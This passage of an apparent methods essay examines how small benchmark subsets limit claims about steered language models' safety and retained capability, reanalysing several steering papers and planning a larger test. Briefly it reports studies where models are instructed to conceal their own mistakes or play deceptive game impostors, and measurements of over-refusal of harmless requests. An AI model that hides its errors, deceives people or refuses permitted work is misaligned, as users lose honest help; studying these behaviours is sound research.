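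A model and its steered version usually have even closer scores. Suppose steering lowers a safety score by 2 points, turning 6% of all items from pass to fail and 4% from fail to pass. On 51 random items, the steered version would score lower only 59% of the time, tie 17% of the time, and look safer about a quarter of the time. An adaptive test that ranks ten held-out models with an average correlation of 0.91 may do somewhat better here than random items, but we can't tell from the correlation how much better.

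### When almost every model passes

Scores on safety benchmarks also tend to cluster near the maximum, a problem MMLU mostly doesn't have. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models had safety scores above 95%. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, found average pass rates of 92% to 94% on three of the four datasets they examined from HELM Safety, Stanford's public collection of safety results. Only HarmBench, at 67%, varied enough for them to analyse.

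Spagliardi and colleagues argue that IRT can still separate the models at the top. The 67 models had estimated abilities from 1.19 to 6.06, and models with scores of 95.7% and 99.9% could differ by nearly five units. That difference is real, since the first model gives 43 unsafe answers in 1,000 and the second gives one. But much of the apparent separation comes from the scale. Converting the same two scores to log-odds of a safe answer, without IRT, would put them 3.8 units apart. On every benchmark, the abilities and the plain scores ranked the models almost identically, so IRT mainly changed the spacing between them.

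The abilities also came from all 1,000 items, and a short test gives far less information about models near the ceiling. On a test of 50 items, each with a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of 0, a model with an ability of 0 passes each item 50% of the time. The total Fisher information is 28.1, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 0.19. A model with an ability of 4 passes each item 99.75% of the time, which lowers the total information to 0.28 and raises the standard error to 1.9.

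Software may report a much smaller figure. Spagliardi and colleagues start from a prior in which abilities follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The standard error then becomes

$$SE = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \text{total information}}}$$

For the model with an ability of 4, this gives 0.88. With no answers it would be 1, so the 50 answers contributed very little.

The prior can also make the result misleading. This model, whose true ability is 4, passes all 50 items 88% of the time. When it does, the prior pulls the estimate towards 0, giving 2.3. The formula gives a standard error of 0.48 at that estimate, so the 95% interval runs from 1.4 to 3.2 and misses the true ability. A model with an ability of 3 passes all 50 items 58% of the time and then gets the same estimate. If steering lowered a model's ability from 4 to 3, about half of before-and-after comparisons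 would show no change.

Harder items solve much of this problem. Replacing ten of the 50 with items of difficulty 4 cuts the standard error for the safer model from 1.9 to 0.41, without using the prior. For a model with an ability of 0, the standard error rises only from 0.19 to 0.21. Adaptive testing finds such items automatically, if they exist. On a safety benchmark, a hard item is a prompt that gets an unsafe answer even from fairly safe models, and a benchmark that nearly every model passes has few such prompts. A team working with a very safe model may need to write new adversarial prompts, then run them on enough models to estimate how difficult the prompts are.

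### No failures in 51 questions

Suppose a model answers all 51 items in a random subset safely. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁵¹. Setting that equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate still compatible with the result at the usual standard:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 51 items, the limit is 5.7%. A common shortcut, the "rule of three", is to divide 3 by the number of items.

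| Random items, all safe | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 51 | 5.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that benchmark results can be strong evidence about common failures. A model is nearly 14 times as likely to pass all 520 AdvBench prompts if its failure rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%. Even one failure would favour the lower rate, since a 1% rate should produce about five. But a clean result is only 1.3 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%. A model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 would pass all of AdvBench 59% of the time.

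Showing that one model fails less often than another takes more data. Kaur calculates that AdvBench has 23% power to detect a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, and that 80% power would take about 3,700 prompts per model. This calculation assumes the two models fail independently. If the safer model fails only on prompts where the other also fails, a paired exact test needs about 1,350 prompts, which is still far more than most safety benchmarks contain.

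These limits apply to randomly chosen items, and a selected subset could be better or worse. If the selection favours prompts that often cause failures, a clean result is more reassuring than the table suggests. But both IRT studies, at least when building fixed subsets, dropped items on which the models didn't differ, because such items can't help rank the models. A subset chosen this way can't detect an alteration that makes a model unsafe only on prompts that every earlier model handled safely.

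What counts as one trial also matters. In a result Kaur describes from the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers can't calculate how often a user would receive one. Sampling a single response per prompt doesn't fully solve this, since *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that one run matched the majority verdict of 20 runs on only 92.5% of prompts.

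For very rare failures, ordinary sampling becomes impractical. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) used a million evaluations per model on templates of school mathematics problems, enough to distinguish failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that 2,000 responses per model typically contain no failure, which is too few to show whether fine-tuning made failures rarer. Its method reverses the change that fine-tuning made to the model's word probabilities until failures become common, measures their rate, and uses it to estimate the original rate. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) estimates rare failures in AI agents by multiplying the probabilities of getting from one intermediate stage to the next. For example, three stages with a 10% chance each give an overall rate of 0.1%, and a 10% chance is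 easy to measure. In place of some of the missing data, ALE relies on assumptions about how failures scale, and *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* relies on assumptions about the stages.

### When refusing more raises one score and lowers another

A short test can also accurately estimate a score whose meaning is unclear. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests. Both correlated at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness.

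Five of their eight benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and OR-Bench-Hard is the only one that tests purely for over-refusal. Suppose a steering vector makes a model refuse more of everything, raising the five scores by 10 points each and lowering OR-Bench-Hard by 10. If the other two scores don't change, the average rises by 5 points. A reader of the average would conclude that the model had become safer, when it had become more cautious and less helpful. With one benchmark of each kind, the average wouldn't change.

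Opposing benchmarks also make the average harder to estimate from a subset. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, and 25 adaptively chosen items recovered the ranking with a correlation of 0.79. When they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores so that all three benchmarks measured strictness, the correlation rose to 0.96. For the average of all eight benchmarks, the same reversal raised the correlation for 25 randomly chosen items from 0.65 to 0.82, a larger gain than any item-selection method gave. However, the reversed average measures strictness, so a high value isn't necessarily good.

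The evidence for at least two dimensions is strong, since a single factor explained only 47% of the variance. The third dimension is less certain, and some of the team's statistical criteria favoured only two. The third factor, contextual harm, may partly reflect the scoring method, because the two benchmarks that define it are the only two that the team scored by matching strings of text.

A single benchmark can also measure several abilities. Stewart and colleagues fitted IRT models to 81 models' answers on HarmBench. They predicted held-out answers clearly better with separate abilities for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text than with a single ability. The copyright ability differed most from the others, probably because reproducing a text depends on whether the model memorised it. Copyright items make up a quarter of HarmBench, so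 if steering raises refusals by 8 points on all other items and has no effect on copyright items, the overall score rises by only 6. Ai2, a research institute, found a similar mixture in WildJailbreak, where the harmful prompts mostly track safety and the harmless ones mostly track general reasoning.

WMDP asks about biology relevant to weapons, and Spagliardi and colleagues count a *wrong* answer as safe. Steering that damages a model's knowledge would therefore raise its safety score. This scoring is reasonable if the aim is to remove dangerous knowledge, but a higher score could also come from general damage, so a capability check should accompany it.

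Damage to a model can raise or lower other safety scores, depending on how researchers count unclear answers. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested 26 small models with judges that could label a response safe, harmful or ambiguous. Ambiguous responses, including gibberish and irrelevant text, were so common that the ranking of models changed substantially with the scoring rule. If 60 responses are safe, 10 harmful and 30 ambiguous, the safety score is 60%, 75% or 90%, depending on whether an ambiguous response counts as 0, a half or 1. Spagliardi and colleagues count it as 0 on the benchmarks with judges. A steered model that starts producing gibberish would look less safe under their rule, and safer under a rule that counts everything except harmful answers as safe.

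## What steering papers report and what their numbers support

Steering papers usually report benchmark scores with and without steering, then summarize them with a claim such as "general ability is preserved". Readers can check whether the scores support that claim if they know how many questions the scores are based on.

Three papers from 2025 and 2026 base this claim on 100-item subsets from tinyBenchmarks. One is Vu and Nguyen's study of 216 steered versions. *Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) compared five steering methods on eight small models. *Strategic Deflection* (Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues, 2025) used fine-tuning rather than steering to make three models resist attacks that tamper with the choice of words, but it had to support the same claim.

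Two more papers used MMLU. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) steered a Llama and a Qwen model towards honesty or compassion. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) added vectors for traits such as short-sightedness to six models.

| Paper | Questions behind each capability score | Repetitions and error bars |
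|---|---|---|
| Rachidy and colleagues | 100 (four subsets) | Three runs, with the standard deviation between them |
| Vu and Nguyen | 100 (six subsets) | Curves over 36 angles, no intervals in the text |
| Dang and Ngo | 100 (five subsets) | Models always pick the likeliest word, no intervals |
| Li and colleagues | Not stated | One run, no intervals |
| Herbster and colleagues | Not stated for MMLU | Intervals for another benchmark, none for MMLU |

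None of the capability tables gives the number of discordant items. The five papers are individual cases, not a survey, so they can't show how common these practices are. The closest thing to a survey is Singh's audit of 16 claims about compressed models.

### What "approximately 100%" retention rests on

Dang and Ngo report "approximately 100%" capability retention for their own method. The table gives the changes in percentage points for the seven smaller models. On the largest, Gemma-2-9b, the scores on ARC, GSM8K, MMLU and Winogrande didn't change at all.

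| Model | ARC | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Winogrande | Net change in 500 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1 | +3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −1 | +3 | −4 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | −6 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −8 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +2 |

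The scores are plain averages, since the paper defines accuracy as the share of right answers and every score in its table is a whole percentage. The error figures published with tinyBenchmarks therefore don't apply. A before-and-after comparison on these 500 questions is still valid, but it doesn't directly measure the change on the full benchmarks.

If 10% of Llama-3.1-8B's results changed in one direction or the other, a test on one subset could reliably detect only a loss of about 9 points or more, as calculated earlier. An unchanged score on one subset would rule out only losses above about 5 points, while an unchanged score on all five subsets pooled would rule out losses above 2.1 points.

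The table itself suggests that far fewer than 10% of the results changed. If a subset has n items, a share d of them is discordant and the true net loss is Δ, then the average squared change in the number of right answers, for items that change independently, is

$$nd + n(n-1)\Delta^2$$

The second term can't be negative, so the expected number of discordant items is at most the average squared change, which is 2.6 over the 35 changes in the table. That implies a discordant share of about 3% or less and lowers the upper limit on Llama-3.1-8B's average loss to about 1 point. The claim of near-complete retention is better supported than one would expect from 100-item subsets, at least for the average over the five.

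This estimate of discordance is rough because the 6-point loss on GSM8K alone contributes 36 of the total of 92. GSM8K's average squared change is also much larger, at 8.6 compared with 1.1 for the other four subsets. That makes sense because worked mathematics solutions are long, and steering can cause an error at any word.

The same calculation gives different limits for two methods with similar totals. On Llama-3.2-1B, Dang and Ngo's method lost a net 1 answer in 500 and a competing method lost 3. But the competing method's five net changes were −6, −3, −8, +10 and +4, so it probably altered far more answers. Estimating discordance from the average squared change gives an upper limit on the average loss of about 2 points for Dang and Ngo's method and 5.5 for the competing method.

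Qwen2.5-1.5B, the second-smallest model tested, lost 6 points on GSM8K, which could be noise or a substantial loss of mathematical ability. If ten answers went from right to wrong and four from wrong to right, p is 0.18 and the 95% interval runs from a 1-point gain to a 13-point loss. If six went from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, p is 0.031, which would not be significant after correcting for 35 comparisons.

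### Collapses to zero, and what a zero means

Some effects in the same table are large enough to be clear without a statistical test. Dang and Ngo also tested the older method of adding a vector, at the setting with the strongest effect on the target behaviour. Qwen2.5-3B's GSM8K score fell from 88% to 0%. If losses and gains were equally likely, the probability of 88 losses and no gains would be about 6 in 10²⁷. The model's scores on the other four subsets fell to 0% or 1%, and the scores of two Gemma models collapsed in the same way.

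A model that guessed on four-option questions would score about 25%, so a score of zero means that the model has stopped producing answers the marking software can read. The collapse is real, but it shows that the model can no longer respond properly, not that it has lost its knowledge.

Unreadable answers may affect the unsteered models too. The unsteered Llama-3.2-1B scored 31% on Winogrande, which has two options per question, so guessing would average 50% and almost never score that low. If some of the model's answers were correct but in the wrong format, a steering method could raise the score just by fixing the format. Small gains on this subset are therefore weak evidence that steering made the model better at the task.

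A sample of 100 questions can also establish some losses that fall between the tiny changes and the collapses. Dang and Ngo ran the adaptive version of angular steering on Qwen2.5-7B. TruthfulQA fell by 16 points and Winogrande by 14, while MMLU rose by 5. If the TruthfulQA drop came from 20 questions that became wrong and 4 that became right, p is 0.0015. On Qwen2.5-3B, TruthfulQA fell by 26 points with the same method.

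Vu and Nguyen, who invented that method, had also found damage to Qwen2.5-3B, at angles from 160° to 280°. But they singled out only that model, although they also tested Qwen2.5-7B. Differences in marking may explain part of the disagreement. Vu and Nguyen used the LM Evaluation Harness, a software package that usually marks multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities of the options, so the model doesn't have to write a readable answer. Dang and Ngo extracted each answer from the model's text. They also used their own implementation and chose the angle differently, and either of these differences could also have contributed.

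Vu and Nguyen scored GSM8K responses with two rules. One accepted only answers in a set format, and the other took the last number in the response. The strict rule gave much lower scores because Qwen2.5-3B often reached the right answer in the wrong format. They warn that both rules are sensitive to formatting, which makes accuracy fluctuate noticeably between steering angles.

At any single angle, the six subsets contain 600 questions in total. If 10% of results changed and the pooled score did not, this would rule out an average loss above about 2 points. That limit would be useful, but readers can't work it out from curves. Neighbouring angles add little evidence because the steered models behave almost identically.

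### What a standard deviation of 0.00 leaves out

The main result of Rachidy and colleagues is far too large to be noise. They tested models on 520 harmful prompts under an attack. After fine-tuning, the share of unsafe responses fell from 89% to 9% in Llama-3.2-3B and from 95% to 13% in Mistral-7B. A single AI judge classified the responses, but no plausible judging error would account for drops this large.

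Their capability scores are harder to read. They used gp-IRT and averaged three runs:

| Subset | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48 → 46 | 63 → 62 | 62 → 61 |
| TruthfulQA | 45 → 48 | 48 → 50 | 66 → 72 |
| GSM8K | 22 → 24 | 63 → 63 | 46 → 45 |

Every MMLU and TruthfulQA score is reported with a standard deviation of 0.00, which means only that the three runs gave the same result to two decimal places. All three used the same 100 questions, so the figure leaves out the error from the choice of questions. It probably leaves out seed noise too, because three separately trained models would be unlikely to agree that closely on both subsets. The runs were most likely repeated evaluations of one trained model.

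The team calls some small decreases on GSM8K and HellaSwag "non-significant" without showing a test. One is a fall from 74 ± 2 to 72 ± 1 on HellaSwag. If those figures are standard deviations over three runs, the 95% interval for the change extends from about a 2-point gain to a 6-point loss, and it covers only the variation between runs. The decrease is not significant, but the true loss could still be large enough to matter to many users.

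On MMLU, the losses of 1 and 2 points are about the size of gp-IRT's average error of 1.6 points for an ordinary model. Much of that error should cancel when a model is compared with its fine-tuned version, but nobody has measured how much. Small losses in all three models are weak evidence of harm, because the models answered the same questions and their scores would all move in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance.

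The 6-point gain on TruthfulQA is the change most likely to be real. gp-IRT's average error on that benchmark is 1.1 points. Even if the errors before and after fine-tuning were independent, they would typically differ by about 2 points, and the gain is roughly three times that. Rachidy and colleagues describe it as a slight improvement within broadly stable performance. It may well be an improvement, but it also suggests that the fine-tuning changed how Mistral-7B answers ordinary questions. Researchers checking that nothing changed should treat an unexplained gain as a warning too.

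### Working out a missing number of questions

Herbster and colleagues tested three ways of steering. The first adds the same vector at every token (a word or piece of a word). The other two change a token's activation only if it isn't already on the honest side of a boundary. One moves the activation to a fixed target, and the other reflects it across the boundary.

In the honesty test, Llama-3.3-70B received a hidden instruction to conceal a mistake it had made. A judge model scored its honesty from 0 to 100 across 112 scenarios. The table gives those scores and MMLU accuracy under each kind of steering.

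| Steering | Honesty score | MMLU, honesty vector | MMLU, compassion vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 82.2 | 82.2 |
| Same vector everywhere | 75 | about 69 | about 75 |
| Fixed target | 77 | 65.8 | 78.3 |
| Reflection | 62 | 78.9 | 82.1 |

The honesty scores have errors of 2 to 3 points, apparently standard errors, so the gains of 38 to 53 points are far too large to be noise. The difference between 75 and 77 is too small to rank the first two methods. The team chose the layer and strength from a large sweep on the same kind of test, which may have inflated the gains a little. But with the same settings, all three methods also raised honesty on MASK, a separate benchmark, from 54% to between 76% and 81%.

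Herbster and colleagues don't state how many MMLU questions they ran, but their scores imply a minimum. Scores that round to 82.1 and 82.2 differ by less than 0.2 points. If every question counts equally, a score on n questions moves in steps of 100/n points, so n must be more than 500.

With 500 questions and 10% of results discordant, the 3.3-point loss from reflection under honesty steering is 2.3 standard errors from zero. The same loss on all 14,000 questions would be 12 standard errors from zero. So the method probably reduces the model's knowledge slightly, and the team's statement that it stays within about 3 points is fair. The 16-point loss from the fixed-target method is too large to be noise under any plausible design.

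The team also found a likely cause. On Llama, ordinary text tends to fall on the wrong side of the honesty boundary, so the fixed-target method steers the model even on questions that have nothing to do with honesty. The same method preserved capability on Qwen3.6-27B, so a method that preserves capability on one model may not do so on another.

### "Virtually unchanged"

Li and colleagues describe scores on MMLU and TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, as "virtually unchanged" across all models and behaviours. They steered each model towards and away from three traits, giving six steered versions per model.

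| Model | MMLU, unsteered | MMLU, six steered versions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 66.6 | 66.5 to 67.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 46.1 | 42.9 to 58.4 |
| Qwen 14B | 78.2 | 75.0 to 78.4 |
| Qwen 32B | 82.7 | 81.1 to 81.4 |
| Llama 7B | 59.6 | 51.1 to 56.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 22.0 | 22.0 in all six |

The description fits Qwen 3B well but not Llama 7B, which lost between 3.6 and 8.5 points in all six versions, or 6 points on average. The paper doesn't state the number of questions, but the decimals again imply more than 500. Even if 20% of results were discordant, the largest loss would be more than four standard errors from zero. Li and colleagues add that the largest changes are typically below 5%, and 29 of the 36 MMLU changes are indeed 5 points or less. The other seven are all in two models, and most of them are large.

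Qwen 7B is the other exception, and it mostly improved, by up to 12.3 points. Its unsteered score is oddly low, 20 points below that of the smaller Qwen 3B, whereas Dang and Ngo found the 7B version slightly ahead on their MMLU subset. The unsteered model probably gave many answers that the software couldn't read, and some steering vectors happened to fix that. If so, the baseline can't show whether steering did any harm, because more readable answers could hide lost knowledge.

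Gemma 7B's results can't show harm either. Its score of 22.0% is below the 25% expected from guessing, so it showed almost no ability that could decline. Its six identical scores are consistent with perfect retention, but also with a model that always chose the same letter.

The TriviaQA results raise a similar doubt. Each of the four Qwen models scored the same, to a tenth of a point, in all six steered versions as it did without steering, even though the same vectors changed these models' MMLU scores by up to 12 points. The steering may not have been active during the TriviaQA runs. The table isn't enough to confirm this, but a team that sees such a result should check that the steered model's text differs from the unsteered model's.

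Qwen 32B lost between 1.3 and 1.6 points in every version, whichever trait the team chose and whether they steered towards or away from that trait. If the team ran the full MMLU, losses of this size are probably not noise. But the losses are so similar that they may come from some difference between the steered and unsteered set-ups, not from the vectors. Running the steered set-up with a strength of zero would show whether they do.

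### When lost ability could explain the main result

Both teams that ran MMLU used it as a capability check to support their main findings, so a weak check weakens those findings too. Li and colleagues argue that steering changed their models' safety behaviour directly, not by damaging the models in general. Their MMLU results support this for Qwen 3B, but general damage could still have contributed to the change in Llama 7B.

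Herbster and colleagues offer a clearer case. They had copies of Llama-3.3-70B play Among Us, a game in which two impostors win by deceiving the rest of the crew. The crew won 49% of games without steering. When the team steered the impostors towards honesty, the crew won 95% of games with the fixed-target method and 80% with reflection.

The team attributes the change to honesty because, it says, these two methods restore it "without measurable capability loss". But the fixed-target method had lowered the same model's MMLU score by 16 points with the same honesty vector. An impostor that reasons worse would presumably lose more games too, so some of the fixed-target method's extra 15-point change in wins may come from poorer play. The reflection result is better evidence for the honesty explanation, since that method lowered MMLU by only about 3 points. Steering the impostors with an unrelated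 vector that lowers MMLU by about 16 points would help separate the effect of honesty from that of poorer play.

### A positive average can hide a third of the cases

A precise average can still leave out what a user most needs to know. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama-2-7B on 36 datasets like those in Braun's study of steering vectors, with 500 test questions per dataset. For each question, they measured how far steering shifted the model's preference towards the answer that showed the target behaviour.

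The average shift over the datasets was positive for every type of prompt used to build the vectors. But steering shifted the preference the wrong way on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset.

A simple model shows that these findings are compatible. If the shifts follow a bell curve and a third of them are negative, the average shift is 0.43 standard deviations above zero. With 500 questions, the standard error of the average is the standard deviation divided by √500, so the average is 9.6 standard errors above zero. A paper that reported only this average and its p-value would present overwhelming evidence that the method works on average, but would omit that it backfires on a third of the questions.

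More questions would make the p-value smaller without changing that share. If a third of the shifts in a dataset go the wrong way, 500 questions give a 95% interval of roughly 29% to 37% for that share, which is precise enough to be useful. A paper that already has the individual shifts can report this figure without further experiments.

The share counts every negative shift, however small, and many of these shifts may be too slight to change the model's answer. A vector with no consistent effect would shift about half of the questions each way, so the worst datasets, at 50%, look like cases where steering didn't work. Reporting how many answers changed in each direction would show how much of the problem a user would notice.

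Capability scores have the same limitation, since an MMLU score can stay the same when steering breaks some answers and fixes an equal number of others. A user who relied on the model for the broken answers would find it less capable.

### Side effects that a multiple-choice test misses

MMLU answers are single letters, so the scores show little about how a model behaves over a long conversation. Herbster and colleagues ran 40 ten-turn conversations with a user in distress. When they added the same compassion vector everywhere, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to about 18% by the ninth turn. With reflection, the share stayed stable. At high strengths, adding the vector everywhere also lengthened replies to single questions from about 360 tokens to about 1,000.

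Steering can also change traits it wasn't meant to change. Herbster and colleagues cite SteeringSafety, a 2025 suite of 17 safety datasets, where this often happened when the target trait changed. They also note that the suite doesn't check whether the steered text is still coherent, so even a broad set of tests can miss this basic kind of damage.

Li and colleagues found that one of their vectors, for opposition to LGBTQ rights, also made Qwen models refuse a much larger share of harmless requests. At the same strength, the vector left Qwen 3B's MMLU score half a point above its unsteered score.

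## Planning a small evaluation that can support its claim

Suppose a team has a steering vector that makes a model refuse dangerous requests more reliably, and wants to show that the vector lowers general ability by less than 2 points. A hundred questions are too few, because even an unchanged score would be consistent with a true loss of about 5 points. About 2,000 questions drawn at random from MMLU's 14,000 are enough, if the team makes a few decisions before seeing the results.

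### A claim, a margin and a test that steering can affect

The team first writes down the claim: "At the strength we recommend, steering lowers this model's MMLU accuracy by less than 2 points." It then needs to justify the 2-point margin without relying on the results. It might argue that its users already accept a 2-point loss when they switch to a compressed version of the model.

This claim is narrower than one about general ability. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models while limiting losses on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, and found that settings protecting scores on these benchmarks could still damage abilities the benchmarks don't test. To support the broader claim, a team has to run a separate non-inferiority test for each ability.

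The steering also has to be able to change the score. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) added their vector only at the last token. They read each MMLU answer from a single pass through the model, so the vector acted only once, and accuracy stayed flat at every strength. When they steered at all token positions, accuracy fell from 80% to 36%. They switched to GSM8K, where the model writes out a solution and the vector acts again at each new token. Adding more questions to the original test would not have revealed a loss. Running one setting that ought to break the model is an easy way to check for this problem.

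### Choosing the strength on other questions

The team has eight candidate steering strengths. It runs the original model and all eight steered versions on 100 random MMLU questions, discards the strengths that clearly damage the model, and picks the remaining one with the best refusal rate on a separate set of prompts. It then fixes that strength and excludes those 100 questions from the final test, so any luck in the choice won't affect the final result.

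Raj used this kind of design on a larger scale. For each behaviour and direction of steering, Raj chose a steering strength using about 1,500 questions per benchmark, then tested it on new questions. A setting passed if the behaviour still changed as intended and the lower confidence limit on each benchmark stayed within the allowed loss. With an allowed loss of 1 point, 37.5% of settings passed, compared with 72.7% at 3 points and 76.8% at 5.

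Many of the failures at 1 point may be noise. If 5% of answers changed, the 95% limit on 1,500 questions would be about 0.95 points below the observed change. A harmless setting would then pass only if its score hardly fell, which would happen about half the time on each benchmark. Noise in the capability scores is much less likely to explain the failures at 5 points. However, some behaviours had fewer than 100 test questions, which may have been too few to confirm the intended change.

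### How many questions to run

The number of questions needed depends on the share of discordant items, those that change from right to wrong or the reverse, so the team runs a pilot with the chosen strength. In the pilot, 20 of 200 new questions (10%) are discordant. At that rate, ruling out a 2-point loss with 80% power takes about 1,550 questions.

But 20 out of 200 is a rough estimate. The Wilson interval for the discordant share runs from 6.6% to 14.9%, so the team might need between about 1,000 and 2,300 questions. The team chooses 2,000, which gives at least 80% power if the true share is 13% or lower.

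The pilot should use the same benchmark as the main test. Kübler and colleagues found that one form of compression changed 9% of results across a suite of benchmarks but 15.5% on MMLU-Pro. A team that planned an MMLU-Pro test from the overall figure would run little more than half the questions it needed.

If the model's answers vary randomly between runs, the team could also ask each question more than once. Suppose rerunning the unsteered model changes 4% of results and the steered model is equally noisy. Prediction noise then accounts for 4 of the 10 percentage points of discordance. Running every question twice halves that part, so the team needs 1,240 questions instead of 1,550, but it has to collect 2,480 answers from each version.

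If the benchmark has no more questions, repeats can still help. In an example from Miller with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. For multiple-choice questions answered with a single letter, Miller suggests scoring the probability that the model gives to the right letter. This removes prediction noise in a single run, and would reduce the number of questions the team needs to about 930. However, a steered model that can no longer write a readable answer may still give the right letter a high probability, so this scoring would miss that damage.

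### Naming the main comparison, then running it

Before the main run, the team records the model, the strength, the 2,000 questions, the margin and the rule for marking unreadable answers. It also names the MMLU comparison as the one that decides the claim. It can still report other benchmarks, but a good result on one of them can't replace a bad result on MMLU.

A team that has to change its plan can do so openly. Bhandari and Wade had registered MMLU as their main capability test, and they recorded the switch to GSM8K as a dated departure from the plan. They also decided in advance how to label results from 90% intervals. They labelled steering's effect on the capability of an 8-bit model "equivalent" to its effect on the full-precision one, with an interval for the difference from a 2.6-point loss to a 0.7-point gain. For 4-bit models, the interval ran from a 6.7-point loss to a 3.3-point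 gain, and they labelled the result "inconclusive".

Suppose the team gets these counts:

| | Right after steering | Wrong after steering |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 1,212 | 108 |
| **Wrong before** | 96 | 584 |

The score falls from 66.0% to 65.4%. The standard error of the loss is 0.71 points, so the upper limit is 0.6 + 1.645 × 0.71, or about 1.8 points, and the team can make its claim. If 115 answers had been lost and 89 gained, the loss would have been 1.3 points with an upper limit of 2.5, and the result would have been inconclusive.

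The table compares this design with the two obvious alternatives, assuming that 10% of items are discordant. Answers include both versions of the model.

| Questions | Answers | Loss ruled out if the score doesn't change | Chance that a harmless method passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | above 5.2 points | 16% |
| 2,000 | 4,000 | above 1.2 points | 88% |
| 14,000 | 28,000 | above 0.4 points | over 99% |

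With 100 questions, a harmless method passes only if the steered model happens to score a few points higher than the unsteered one. The 2,000-question design requires 4,000 MMLU answers, and choosing the steering strength and running the pilot add 1,300, for a total of 5,300. That is about 4% of the number of answers Vu and Nguyen collected for their 216 steered versions.

If steering truly lowers the score by 1 point, the loss is within the margin, but the test has only a 41% chance of confirming that it is. A team that expects a small real loss needs more questions or a wider margin.

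*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* used a test of this size. It drew 2,000 random MMLU questions with a fixed seed and gave the same questions to every model at every steering strength.

### Using past answers without inheriting their bias

Past models' answers can further reduce the number of questions needed, but a steered model may not behave like past models. Augmented inverse-propensity weighting (AIPW) limits this risk. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, it was the method that still beat the plain average over a random sample of questions on stronger models.

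Like Wu and colleagues' estimator, it corrects its predictions with real results. It averages the predictions over all items and adds the average prediction error on a random sample:

$$\text{AIPW} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat{p}_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{sample}}(y_i - \hat{p}_i)$$

Here N is the number of items in the full benchmark, n is the number in the sample, p̂ is a prediction and y is the model's actual result. Suppose the predictions average 70% over the benchmark and 69% over the sampled items, but the model gets 64% of the sample right. The predictions were 5 points too high on the sample, so the estimate for the full benchmark is 70 − 5, or 65%. This is a point above the sample's plain average because the sample was slightly harder than the benchmark as a whole.

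Bad predictions don't bias this estimate. Over repeated random samples, the average prediction is the same on the sample as on the whole benchmark, so the predictions cancel and leave the model's true score. Even if the predictions don't account for the virus questions that a steered model now refuses, the random sample still contains those questions in the right proportion on average.

This argument assumes that the predictions don't depend on the sample. But Zhang and colleagues fit the prediction formula to the new model's answers on the same sample, which can introduce a small bias that disappears as the sample grows. *BayesAME* (Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues, 2026) proves that a closely related estimate is unbiased if each sampled item's prediction comes from a fit that leaves that item out.

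Good predictions reduce the number of items needed because the variance of the estimate depends on the prediction errors instead of the raw results. If well-scaled predictions correlate with the results at r and the sample is a small part of the benchmark, the variance falls by a fraction r². With a correlation of 0.6, the team needs 36% fewer items for the same precision. If the predictions are the same for every item, the estimate is the plain average.

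With 50 items, Zhang and colleagues found an average error of 3.3 points for AIPW and 4.8 for the plain average when new models resembled old ones. For stronger models, the errors were 4.0 and 4.6. With 200 items, AIPW's advantage on stronger models had almost disappeared. They attribute this to the sample covering more of the benchmark, which leaves less to predict.

A before-and-after comparison already gets much of this benefit. If the "prediction" for each item is the unsteered model's result, AIPW gives the unsteered model's full score plus the average change on the sample. The estimated loss is then the same paired loss that the team calculated from its 2,000 questions. Past answers can reduce the number of questions further only if they help predict which results steering will change. Results from steering with the same vector at other strengths might do that. With a correlation of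 0.5 between predicted and actual changes, 1,500 questions would give the same precision as 2,000. But someone would first have to run those other strengths on the full benchmark, so this makes sense mainly for a team with many versions to test.

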